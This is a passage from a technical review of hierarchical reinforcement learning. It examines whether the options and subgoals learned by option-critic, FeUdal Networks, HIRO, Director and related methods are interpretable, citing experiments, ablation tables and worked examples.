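The distance is 0 if two options choose every action with the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. For example, if one option moves up 90% of the time and down 10%, and the other moves up 80% of the time and down 20%, the distance is about 0.1. Training rewards the agent for a high average distance between its options. The table gives results for some of the Atari games and simulated robots, with four options in each. The usage figures come from one run per task, while the distances and scores are averages.

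| Task | Distance, without → with | Use of the busiest option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.29 → 0.93 | 100% → 100% | 1,688 → 1,724 |
| Asterix | 0.50 → 0.92 | 99.5% → 56% | 4,322 → 3,986 |
| Hero | 0.52 → 0.93 | 67% → 75% | 14,714 → 15,230 |
| Hopper | 0.79 → 0.99 | 100% → 51% | 1,393 → 1,378 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.84 → 1.00 | 100% → 100% | 1,404 → 1,773 |

The distances rose almost to their maximum, and most scores barely changed. In Seaquest and HalfCheetah, one option still chose every action. The other three differed from it greatly, but an option that never runs can differ without lowering the return. A high distance is therefore poor evidence that an agent has divided its task among its options.

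The best evidence that an option has a purpose comes from a simulated swimmer rewarded for moving forward and for using little effort. With the distance term, one of the main options was associated with more forward movement. But Hyun and colleagues concluded that they had separated the options without being able to interpret them.

### Limiting what each option can sense

In attention option-critic, Chunduru and Precup give each option a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the parts of the agent's observation. An option receives almost no information from the parts where its mask is close to 0, so it can't easily act well everywhere. A limit like this can make the reward itself favour several options. The agent learns the masks from the task's reward and two added terms. One penalises masks that resemble each other, and the other, used in the four-rooms grid, penalises abrupt changes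 in a mask along the agent's path.

In a four-rooms example, the four options were in control 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1% of the time, and each worked mainly in its own area. When the goal moved or a doorway closed, the options kept their areas and much of their behaviour, whereas ordinary option-critic largely relearned its options. A person can read the mask as a map of where an option is likely to run, which is more than the other repairs provide. The map is only approximate, because in states where an option's mask was below 0.01, the agent still used that option with a probability of 0.17.

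An area also differs from a subgoal because it shows only where an option works. To predict the next move, a person would also need to know where the option leads. The areas partly depend on the researchers' choices, since Chunduru and Precup set the weights of the extra terms by hand and picked values that gave the most diverse options, judged partly by eye. With eight options and the same weights, some runs failed to finish learning in the time allowed.

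Chunduru and Precup also tried fixing the masks so that each option worked in exactly one room. This division is easy to understand and probably the one most people would choose, but the agent learned more slowly with it than with learned masks or ordinary option-critic. Allowing two options per room helped, but learning was still slower. They suggest that fixed masks take away the agent's choice of option, so every option has to be good before the agent can do well.

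The method divided Seaquest in yet another way. With two options, one was in control about 70% of the time and appeared to focus on fish and divers near the middle of the screen. The other appeared to focus on the oxygen bar and on objects entering at the edges. Bacon and colleagues had found one option for moving up and another for moving down, while Hyun and colleagues had found one option that did everything. The three setups differ in more than one way, so comparing them isn't a clean test of whether the game's reward favours one division. Still, if it strongly did, the results would probably be more alike.

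### NetHack and rewards written by people

All these agents were small, and more training might produce better options. Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, trained a hierarchical agent on a far larger scale, for 20 billion steps of NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores randomly generated dungeons, fights monsters and manages limited resources. Their system, SOL, processes experience at least 25 times as fast as the earlier hierarchical systems they compared it with. SOL scored well above agents without a hierarchy, and its score was still rising at the end of training.

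Its two options are easy to understand. With one, the agent fights, explores new levels and gains points, but loses health on average. With the other, it behaves cautiously and recovers health, which keeps it alive longer. The upper-level policy uses the aggressive option more often and switches to the cautious one in between.

But these options did not come from the game's reward alone. Before training, Henaff and colleagues wrote a separate reward for each option, the change in score for one and the change in health for the other. The agent learned how to raise each quantity and when to switch, but people had already chosen the two quantities. Instead of learning a termination function, SOL's upper level chooses each option together with a running time, which is a power of two from 1 to 128 steps. The drift towards constant stopping therefore can't arise in the same way, and the separate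 rewards encourage the two options to behave differently.

The names "score" and "health" came before the learned behaviour, and the measured changes in score and health matched them. This is better evidence for a name than a description researchers think of after watching a few runs, though it covers only averages over each use of an option. The health option also has no definite condition for success, and runs until its time is up whether or not the character has recovered.

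Henaff and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy or the extra rewards explained the improvement. In a small test game, the agent fought a horde of zombies and had to retreat to a temple to heal. Healing takes dozens of steps and earns no points, but it lets the agent survive later fights. An agent without a hierarchy stalled after about five kills, even when it also received the health reward. A version of SOL that used only the task's reward stalled at about the same point, while the full system kept improving. Across their experiments, the version with only the task's reward did no better than agents without a hierarchy. Henaff and colleagues leave the problem of creating option rewards automatically to future work.

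## FeUdal Networks: subgoals as directions in a learned space

The options in option-critic have no goals of their own. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) builds on Dayan and Hinton's managers and workers. The manager in FeUdal Networks (FuN) generates its own goals as vectors in a space that it also learns, rather than choosing among five fixed orders.

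### From the screen to an action

At every step, a perception module shared by both levels compresses the game's screen into a list of numbers, z. The manager converts z into its *latent state* s, another list of numbers that are internal to the network and unlabeled. The manager then outputs a goal g, an arrow of length 1 in the same space as s. The goal specifies which way the latent state should move over the next ten steps, but not how far.

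Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to fixed destinations because a worker can shift the latent state in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many situations. Their examples are evading an enemy and swimming up for air.

The manager issues a new goal at every step, and the worker adds up the most recent goals so that the signal it follows changes gradually. It multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, φ, to get w, a shorter list of 16 numbers. The worker's own network, which receives z but not the goal, produces a matrix U with one row of 16 numbers for each action. Multiplying each row by w gives every action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

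FuN leaves out the learned constant, called a bias, that networks often add after a multiplication like the one by φ. With a bias, w could become constant, and the worker's policy could stop depending on the manager's goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that without a bias, the goal always influences the policy.

That conclusion holds for opposite goals. Reversing the summed goal reverses the sign of every score, so the most likely action becomes the least likely. But the worker can still treat two different goals alike. Suppose w has only two numbers, (0.9, 0.4) under one goal and (0.9, −0.4) under another. If the second number in every row of U is zero, both goals give the same action probabilities. The manager could also learn to send nearly the same goal all the time. So the lack of a bias doesn't show whether the worker responds to differences between the goals it actually receives.

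### How each level learns

Both levels learn from the *cosine similarity* between two arrows, written d_cos. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The worker's intrinsic reward is

r^I_t = (1/c) Σ_{i=1}^{c} d_cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

Here c is the horizon of ten steps. The formula compares the goal set at each of the last ten steps with the direction the latent state has moved since that step. The reward is the average of the ten comparisons.

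In a two-dimensional example, the latent state starts at (4, 5) and the goal is (0.6, 0.8). If the latent state is (7, 9) ten steps later, it has moved by (3, 4), which is in the goal's direction, so the similarity is 1. If it is (7, 5), it has moved by (3, 0), and the similarity is 0.6. A much smaller move to (4.3, 5.4) also gives a similarity of 1, because the similarity depends only on the direction of the move.

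The manager learns from the task's reward alone, using the update

∇g_t = A^M_t · ∇_θ d_cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ))

The advantage A^M_t is the return the agent obtained minus the manager's estimate of that return, and θ stands for the manager's parameters. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the latent state moved if the return was higher than estimated, and away from it if the return was lower. If the worker in the example ended at (7, 5) and the advantage was positive, the goal would turn from (0.6, 0.8) towards (1, 0). The formula treats the latent states as fixed, because otherwise the manager could improve the match by changing how it represents states instead of choosing a better goal.

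Vezhnevets and colleagues call this rule a *transition policy gradient*. They treat the worker's ten steps as one jump and assume that the probability of the jump's direction is proportional to e^{d_cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)}, so directions close to the goal are the most likely. Under that assumption, the update is an ordinary policy gradient for a manager that chooses among jumps. The assumption should become more accurate as the worker learns to follow its goals.

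### Cutting the path between the levels

Vezhnevets and colleagues do not let gradients from the worker's actions flow back into the manager's goals, so a goal has to describe a direction in the latent space that leads to reward. They argue that training the whole network together would strip the goals of "any semantic meaning" and make them mere internal variables. Training would then adjust a goal's numbers in whatever way improved the worker's actions. The same numbers might lead to "move left" in one room and "jump" in another, and no one could say whether the worker had achieved the goal.

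In this argument, "semantic meaning" means roughly that the goals are grounded. Anyone with access to the network can measure the degree to which the latent state followed a goal. Neither formula favours directions that a person could name, so a single direction might mix a submarine's depth with the number of enemies and the colour of the background.

The cut also doesn't ensure that the worker follows the manager's goals. Dayan and Hinton withheld the task's reward from subordinates, but FuN's worker maximises R + αR^I, where R is the return from the task, R^I is the return from following goals, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The worker can therefore get a higher total return by ignoring a goal. Training also shifts the manager's goals towards whatever movement turned out well. A goal may match the agent's movement because the worker followed it, or because the manager learned to predict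 where the worker would go anyway.

*Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski et al., 2017) includes an example of a worker not pursuing its manager's subgoal in a related system. The manager selects a patch of the screen, and the worker receives intrinsic reward for making that patch change, in addition to the task's reward. In one sequence from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the manager selected a patch over a ladder and the character went there. The manager then selected a different patch, but the worker collected a key instead, which earns points.

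### Waypoints and fixed goals

The best-known evidence that FuN's goals are interpretable also comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly traps and very few rewards, the first of which comes from picking up the key in the first room. For each moment of play in that room, Vezhnevets and colleagues took the manager's goal and found the later state that lay most nearly in the goal's direction. They then counted how often each later frame was the best match. The plot has a few tall bars, at frames that many earlier goals pointed towards. Two of these bars roughly correspond to the ladder and the key, which other researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals for this room.

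Vezhnevets and colleagues call these subgoals "semantically meaningful" too, but here they mean that a person can recognise the places. The match with the hand-made subgoals makes this claim more convincing, because the other researchers chose theirs without seeing FuN's. But the agent can only match its goals to frames it visits, and it has to go to the key to get it. Frames that look unusual to the network could also be the best match for many different directions. Repeating the plot with the goals shuffled between moments would help test these explanations. If the same bars remained, they would reflect the route or the latent space more than the manager's choices.

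The time scale is another difficulty. Training shapes each goal to describe movement over ten steps. Each step repeats an action for four frames, so ten steps last about two-thirds of a second. The description of the plot gives no such limit for the search, so a tall bar at the key may include goals from much earlier. This would be a useful finding if the directions stayed valid for that long, but the plot alone doesn't show that they do.

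Vezhnevets and colleagues used a more direct method for the submarine game Seaquest. They recorded goals during play, picked one at random and gave it to the worker unchanged for a whole episode. They then averaged the submarine's positions into a heat map. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and the researchers describe one of the resulting sub-policies as swimming up for air. They also held random goals fixed for 200 steps in a simulated water maze, a round pool with a hidden platform, and different goals produced visibly different paths.

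Because these experiments change the goal and observe the result, they are stronger evidence that the worker responds to its goals than the waypoint plot is. But they hold one goal fixed for a whole episode, while the worker normally receives a changing stream of goals. The name "swimming up for air" also implies a purpose, while a heat map shows only position. The name would be more convincing if the manager usually sent that goal when oxygen was low. As with option-critic's "up" and "down" options in the same game, nobody tested whether people could use the names to predict the agent's behaviour.

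Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found similar weaknesses in how researchers use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. Explanations drawn from the maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. The paper recommends using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing something in the game. FuN's waypoint plot can be used in the same way. It suggests that the manager is directing the agent toward the ladder, which a researcher could test by moving the ladder or altering the goal.

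### Scores and ablations

In Montezuma's Revenge, FuN solved the first room within 200 million observations, then visited several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. The main baseline was an agent of about the same size with a standard memory network (an LSTM) and no manager. It needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 points, the score for solving the first room, and stayed at that score until about 900 million. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the best five, so a typical run may have done worse.

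In the Atari game Frostbite, FuN scored about seven times as much as the next-best agent. It also clearly beat the other agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar and Gravitar. The LSTM agent scored higher than FuN in Alien, Breakout and Seaquest, so the hierarchy produced readable sub-policies in Seaquest without improving the score.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also changed parts of FuN one by one, a method called ablation.

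| Change to FuN | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Gradients from the worker train the goals, with no intrinsic reward | Much lower |
| An ordinary policy gradient trains the goals | Much lower |
| Goals are points to reach, not directions | Much lower |
| The worker gets only the intrinsic reward | Lower, but better than the three variants above |
| The manager's horizon is one step | Lower, but less so than with the other changes |
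| The manager has an ordinary LSTM memory | Failed almost completely |

The first row is relevant to the argument for cutting the gradient, but that variant also lacks the intrinsic reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. The comparison also uses scores, which don't directly test the argument's claim about the meaning of subgoals. A waypoint plot for the variant trained end to end would have been a more direct test.

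The mild effect of a one-step horizon is surprising, because the manager then only has to indicate where the latent state should go next, which is hardly a subgoal. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that even then the manager captures something useful about the game and passes it on. If so, much of FuN's advantage may not depend on dividing the task into longer parts. The last row of the table suggests that memory is another source. FuN's manager has ten groups of memory cells that take turns to update, so each can hold information for longer. But this memory design isn't enough by itself, since an agent with the same memory and no hierarchy generally did worse than the ordinary LSTM agent.

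A transfer experiment better supports the claim that goals describe changes in the game rather than particular button presses. Vezhnevets and colleagues took agents trained to repeat each action four times, lengthened the manager's time scale by the same factor, and continued training without the repetition. The worker then had to make four times as many decisions to produce the same movement. The transferred FuN agent learned better than agents trained from scratch in every game tested, while a transferred LSTM agent benefited only in Ms. Pac-Man. But the worker's parameters were transferred too, so the manager's goals may not account for all the benefit.

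### Later uses of the design

Dilokthanakul and colleagues built a system that reached about the same top score as FuN in Montezuma's Revenge with less than a fifth of the observations. They later found that an agent without a hierarchy did just as well when it received the same mixture of task and intrinsic reward, and concluded that their manager's decisions had contributed little. FuN's ablations include no comparable test, such as replacing its manager's goals with random ones.

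*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is more critical. It says that FuN showed no clear benefit over the LSTM agent, and that giving the worker the task's reward makes it unclear whether the manager is useful. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with the results in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge. The second is stronger, although FuN's worker still learned something useful when it received only the intrinsic reward.

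Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt FuN as a baseline for their own method in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They had no official code, so they reproduced FuN's main design choices inside their own system, which sets goals in raw state coordinates. This version never succeeded in three navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot.

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) tested FuN in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. The HERAKLES agent uses a language model as its manager and chooses subgoals described in words. It scored 39.1 out of 100, against 7.8 for FuN. FuN collected wood in 73% of attempts, against 92% for HERAKLES, but made a wooden pickaxe in only 11%, against 47%.

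The gap doesn't show that subgoals in words are better than directions in a latent space. HERAKLES started with a pretrained seven-billion-parameter language model and trained for 200 hours on four H100 processors, while FuN trained for 20 hours on one older V100. Both had only 250,000 steps of play, which is very little for a network that learns its goal space from scratch. Neither Carta and colleagues nor Nachum and colleagues examined what FuN's goals looked like, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original pictures.

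Hafner and colleagues' own system, Director, makes learned goals easier to inspect. Its manager chooses a latent state for the worker to reach, and the worker learns only from how closely it matches that state. Director also learns to reconstruct screen images from latent states, so a person can view each goal as a picture. In Crafter, the pictures showed more wood and stone in the inventory, and at nightfall they showed a cave or small island where the agent could hide. FuN has no decoder to turn its goals into pictures, so an observer has to search for frames that fit them. Director's pictures still need interpretation because each one shows a whole screen. In Crafter, the manager seemed to select goals mostly for the inventory and less for the surrounding landscape, but the pictures include both.

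## HIRO and its successors: subgoals as states the worker must reach

FuN's goals are hard to read because they are directions in a space that the network learns. In the paper that reimplemented FuN as a baseline, Nachum and colleagues proposed HIRO, which expresses each subgoal in coordinates the agent already observes, such as its position in a maze. A person can therefore read the subgoal and check whether the worker reached it.

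### Goals in observed coordinates

HIRO's test robot is the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that the worker moves by applying forces at its joints. Every c steps, the manager outputs a goal g, which lists changes in the robot's observed position: how far to move, how far to turn and how to hold each limb. If the robot's current position is s, the target is s + g. After each step, a fixed formula updates the goal so that the target stays in the same place:

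g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}

Suppose the robot is at (2, 3) and the goal is (4, 0), using only two coordinates. The target is then (6, 3). If the next step takes the robot to (3, 3), the remaining goal is (3, 0).

The worker's intrinsic reward is minus the distance still to go:

r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

In the example, the reward is −3. HIRO's worker gets no other reward, so it can become competent before its manager does, as in Dayan and Hinton's maze.

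Nachum and colleagues chose this goal space to avoid designing one for each task, but they still had to choose its limits. They limited goals to 10 units either way in x and y, but to 0.5 in height and 1 in the torso's orientation. Because the reward is a plain distance, a robot five units from its target gains much more by walking there than by correcting its pose. A person can therefore mostly read the goal as a position in x and y.

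### Relabelling old goals

HIRO learns from stored experience, so it needs much less practice, but this creates a problem for the manager. A stored record might show that the goal +8 led to a certain movement and reward, but the worker has changed since then and would now respond to +8 differently.

HIRO keeps the recorded movement and reward but replaces the goal. It looks for a goal that would make the current worker likely to take the recorded actions, choosing from ten candidates: the original goal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random goals centred on that change. Each candidate g̃ gets the score

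−½ Σ_i ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²

Here a_i is a recorded action, and μ(s_i, g̃_i) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state under the candidate goal.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, and its action is the distance it moves. The old worker covered a quarter of the remaining distance at each step. Starting at position 0 with the goal +8, it moved 2 and then 1.5, and ended at 3.5. The current worker covers half of the remaining distance at each step.

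| Candidate goal | Current worker's actions at positions 0 and 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +8, the original | 4 and 3 | −3.13 |
| +3.5, the actual change | 1.75 and 0.75 | −0.31 |
| +4.5, a random candidate | 2.25 and 1.25 | −0.06 |

HIRO relabels the record with +4.5, even though the robot stopped at 3.5. It chooses the command that would now come closest to producing the old movements, even if that command doesn't match where they led.

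*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which instead relabels the goal with the outcome, +3.5 in the example. This describes the journey correctly, but if every record were relabelled this way, the manager would never learn that the worker can miss a subgoal. HAC therefore also penalises the manager for subgoals that the worker fails to reach.

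*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared HIRO's and HAC's relabelling in a U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's worked better. Nachum and colleagues found that HIRO did quite well without relabelling on easier tasks, but that relabelling helped considerably on the two hardest.

### Raw coordinates or a learned space

Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO on four tasks with versions that borrowed features from FuN. In Ant Gather, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze, it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it must go around a block and shove the block aside. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm so that it can cross. The table gives the score for Ant Gather and success rates for the other tasks, averaged over ten runs.

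| Version | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Goals in a learned space | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for direction only | 0.85 | 16% | 6% | 7% |
| Old goals replaced by roughly the actual movement | 0.41 | 0% | 56% | 1% |
| All three changes | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The HIRO paper concluded that raw observations make better goals than learned representations because they give the worker a strong learning signal from the beginning. Goals in a learned space have little meaning until the space is learned well.

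HIRO's tasks, however, suited raw coordinates. The robot observed its exact position, and in the maze, push and fall tasks the reward depended directly on its distance from a target. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ran HIRO's published code in environments where the robot had simulated range sensors instead. HIRO did poorly there unless the robot also received its true location, so the readable goals had depended on someone supplying the robot's two position coordinates.

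The problem is worse when the observations are camera images. A HIRO manager would have to produce a complete target image, and the distance between two images is a poor measure of how far apart two places are. A learned space can reduce the image to a few numbers, but a person then needs a way to translate those numbers back. So the designer has to trade off goals that people can read immediately against goals that work without hand-picked coordinates.

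### How much a learned space can lose

Compressing the state can also make useful goals impossible to express. If two places have the same code, the manager cannot tell the worker which one to reach. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) worked out how much reward an agent can lose as a result.

The simplest version of their result covers a manager that sets a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every action in every state, some goal makes the worker act with nearly the same effect. "Nearly" means that the probabilities of the next states differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability for any set of next states. Then

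max_s [V*(s) − V_hier(s)] ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ)² · R_max · ε

V* is the value under the best possible policy, V_hier is the value under the best manager restricted to these goals, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. If ε is 0, restricting the manager to these goals loses no value.

The guarantee is weak for larger errors. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198 R_max, which excludes almost nothing because the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200 R_max. The bound is tighter when goals last longer. For goals that last ten steps, ε is a weighted average of the errors over those steps, and the same numbers give a bound of about 21 R_max.

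To turn this into a training method, Nachum and colleagues use two networks. One gives each state a code. The other takes a starting state and the next few actions, and predicts a code for where they lead. Training brings the prediction closer to the codes of states that really followed and pushes it away from the codes of random stored states. The space therefore keeps whatever distinguishes the results of different actions. (The theorem requires a small error in every state, while training only reduces the average over stored experience, so the trained networks don't inherit the guarantee.)

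In Ant Maze, this information was position. The agent's path, plotted in the learned two-dimensional space, had nearly the same U shape as on the map, even when the agent received a coarse overhead image instead of its coordinates. The spaces learned by the other methods were tangled. In every task except a simple one with a moving point, only the researchers' learned space gave results that approached those of an agent given its true x and y.

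The plot alone isn't enough to tell what the numbers in the code represent. In another task, the ant had to push a small block through the corridor, and the observation included both the ant's position and the block's. When the researchers changed one position at a time, the code responded much more to the block's, although early in the journey it mixed the two. Reading the code as the robot's position, as in Ant Maze, would therefore be wrong here.

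The theorem doesn't favour readable axes either. If D, the measure of distance between codes, is Euclidean distance, rotating the whole space changes neither the distances nor the bound. A rotated map of a maze is still easy to recognise, but a rotated code with more dimensions and no map to compare it with might not be.

### Keeping subgoals within reach

A manager that sets goals in raw coordinates can easily place one inside a wall or too far away for the worker to reach. HAC's penalty discourages such goals, and later methods try to prevent them more directly.

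Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the manager to states the worker can reach within k steps. Their method, HRAC, learns which states these are. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the procedure. The agent keeps a table of explored states that records which pairs lie within k steps of each other, then trains a network to place such pairs close together. The network can also classify pairs that include states missing from the table.

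Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit does not lower the best achievable performance in environments without randomness, because a manager can replace any distant subgoal with a nearer state on the way to it. In the four-rooms grid, a limit of seven moves would still let a manager at A choose the doorway N, but it would also allow 24 of the 25 cells in the starting room. The limit therefore makes subgoals achievable but does not make them recognisable.

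*State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to tell the manager's new subgoals from relabelled ones, which fit what the worker has done. The manager learns to produce subgoals that this network can't tell from the relabelled ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2025) introduces HIDI, which generates subgoals with a diffusion model that starts from random noise and refines it in several steps. A statistical model of past subgoals pulls the generated ones towards regions where the agent has experience.

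Both papers measured how far the robot ended up from its subgoal. These are the 2025 results, with success rates for a W-shaped ant maze that gives a reward only near the target. SAGA is the 2022 method.

| Method | Average distance from subgoal | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 10.90 | 59% |
| HRAC | 1.72 | 51% |
| SAGA | 0.95 | 70% |
| HIDI | 0.82 | 87% |

HIRO missed its subgoals by more than six times as much as HRAC did, but solved the maze about as often. HRAC's 51% success rate varied a lot between runs, and HRAC beat HIRO by 75% to 50% when the reward changed continuously with distance. Even so, an agent can often succeed while missing nearly every subgoal by a wide margin.

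The HIRO figures probably don't describe the original agent very well. In the 2022 comparison, the researchers ran HIRO using HRAC's code, and it never solved Ant Push, which the original agent solved 92% of the time. In the maze with rare rewards, its average miss was 14.14 units, with no variation between runs. A goal of 10 units in both x and y has that length, so the manager may have been stuck at the edge of its range.

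### Turning latent goals into pictures

Director, the system by Hafner and colleagues that can display its goals as images, sets goals in a learned representation instead of hand-picked coordinates. Its world model is a network that compresses what the agent sees into 1,024 numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how they will change. Choosing all 1,024 numbers would be very hard for the manager, so another network compresses them into eight symbols with eight possible values each, or about 17 million combinations. The manager picks a combination every eight steps, and Director expands it into a full latent state for the worker to match.

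Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four ant mazes with coloured walls. The robot's only inputs were its camera images and readings from its joints, and it received a reward only while touching the goal object. Director learned to reach the object in all four mazes, while their comparison agent without a hierarchy did so only in the smallest.

In one maze, the decoded goals showed a purple wall in the middle, then the goal object, then a brown wall behind the object. A person can follow this sequence as a route, but its stages aren't fixed. The manager often chose the most distant goal the worker could achieve, and used fewer intermediate goals as the worker improved.

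Other pictures are harder to interpret. In a three-dimensional maze game, an agent that collects an object is teleported to a random place, and the manager's goal was an image of the teleport animation. This goal makes sense only to someone who knows what triggers the animation. For a walking robot, the pictures showed the robot leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the latent goal also specified a high speed, which a still image can't show.

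A latent goal is easier to interpret when it can be compared with a map. *HIQL* (2023) trains a manager and a worker on recorded journeys instead of new practice. In a maze game, its subgoals are codes of ten numbers, and the paper displays each one as the maze position with the closest code. The displayed subgoals led sensibly towards the target. But some position is always closest, even when none matches well, so the display would be more convincing if it also showed how far each subgoal's code was from that of the position displayed.

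In September 2026, *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reported that a version of HIQL often failed to produce valid subgoals in a giant maze. The new method's subgoals stayed valid and led towards the target, but several in a row often fell in the same small area. According to the paper, this happened because the manager was correcting the worker's small errors. Counting each subgoal as a new stage of the journey would therefore give far too many stages.

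### When a readable goal misleads

People can understand a goal and still mispredict what the agent will do. The goal "10 units right, 10 units up" is clear and has an exact test for success, but the robot may stop 11 units away.

HIRO's training allows this because the manager learns only from the task's reward and isn't penalized when the worker misses its target. In the corridor example, the current worker covers three-quarters of the distance to its target in two steps, so a manager that gets the most reward when the robot stops at 6 will learn to send +8. The 2018 paper on learned spaces by Nachum and colleagues treats a goal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior" rather than a place the manager wants the worker to reach. *HG2P* (2024) adds that countless subgoals can lead to the same movements, so the manager has many commands to choose from.

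Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*, go further, arguing that a manager's commands don't need concrete meanings. In their system, the commands are unlabelled codes, and the worker is rewarded for behaving in ways that reveal which code it received. On several robot tasks, this system did better than two hierarchical systems they compared it with.

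A goal can be informative even when the worker misses it by a wide margin. The manager may be setting targets that are too far away but in the right direction, and a person could still read such a goal as a direction. A person could also correct for a regular error, such as the worker stopping three-quarters of the way. The average distance from the subgoal can't distinguish these cases from commands with no visible relation to the route. Plotting the commanded movement against the actual movement would be more useful.

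Director's brown wall is a milder case. According to Hafner and colleagues, the manager chose the wall behind the goal object to make the robot step onto the object. The picture showed the wall, but the reward came from touching the object in front of it.

A small gap between the subgoal and the state the worker reaches can also mislead, because the manager may only be predicting the worker's route, as in FuN. To find out why HIQL fails on long journeys, *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept HIQL's worker but replaced its manager with an oracle that always gave good subgoals nearby. The paper concludes that the worker does well with accurate subgoals and that the manager's errors cause most of the failures. This is good evidence that the worker's route depends on its subgoals, although the test requires already knowing which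 subgoals are good.

Designers can also penalize the manager when the worker misses a subgoal. In *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), a miss ends the episode, and the manager's return is recorded as zero. A manager trained this way loses reward if it steers the worker with unreachable coordinates, so its subgoals should better predict where the robot will be. Someone reading them still might not know why the robot is going there. In Ant Push, a subgoal to the left of the start can be accurate and easy to read, but it looks like a detour to anyone who doesn't know that the robot has to get beside the block to push it out of the way.

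## Controlled tests of where a hierarchy's advantage comes from

HIRO solved robot tasks on which agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress. It may have done so by finding a good way to divide the tasks up, but a hierarchical agent also differs from an ordinary, "flat" agent in several other ways. It commits to a course of action for longer, explores differently and usually has more than one network. Researchers can find out which differences matter by removing them one at a time.

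### Five possible advantages of a manager

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected explanations for hierarchy's advantage from earlier papers, two of which concern time. The first is that a manager that decides every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions per episode, so the effect of a reward reaches its early decisions in fewer updates. The second is that committing to a direction helps an agent explore. After 100 steps of one unit each, an agent that picks a new random direction at every step is typically about 10 units from where it started, while one that keeps each direction for ten steps is about 32 units away.

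Two more explanations concern what the agent's actions mean. A manager chooses positions for the robot to reach, while a flat agent chooses forces at the joints. One explanation is that the value of a position such as "four units right" may be easier to learn than the value of a particular set of forces. The other is that trying random positions takes the robot to more new places than trying random forces. The fifth explanation is that separate networks for the two levels learn better than one shared network.

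The tests used four tasks with the simulated ant: Ant Maze, Ant Push, and two in which the robot had to push a small block to a target. The manager's goals were always changes in x and y, so the researchers supplied a readable goal space from the start.

### Flat agents that explore like a hierarchy

HIRO's ten-step interval sets both how long each goal lasts while the robot gathers experience and how many steps each of the manager's training examples covers. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. Training intervals longer than two or three steps had no clear benefit, and using several steps instead of one was crucial only in Ant Maze and Ant Push. Longer-lasting goals during exploration tended to help in three of the four tasks. But even with a new goal at every step, HIRO often made progress where flat agents made none, so the length of the manager's decisions could not explain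 all of HIRO's advantage.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, taking 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. The shadow agent had to learn the values of joint forces directly, so it should have fallen behind if choosing positions made learning easier. But it did about as well as HIRO in every task except Ant Maze, where it did slightly worse. It did best when each update used the rewards from three steps instead of one. Flat agents that used multi-step rewards without HIRO's data had failed, which suggests that they lacked good experience to learn from.

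The shadow agent still depended on a hierarchy for part of its data, so the researchers built two methods without a hierarchy. In Explore & Exploit, two flat agents take turns controlling the robot. One maximises the task's reward. The other, which is in control about a fifth of the time, learns to reach positions picked by a random process. In Switching Ensemble, five flat agents all maximise the task's reward, and a randomly chosen one controls the robot for each stretch of steps.

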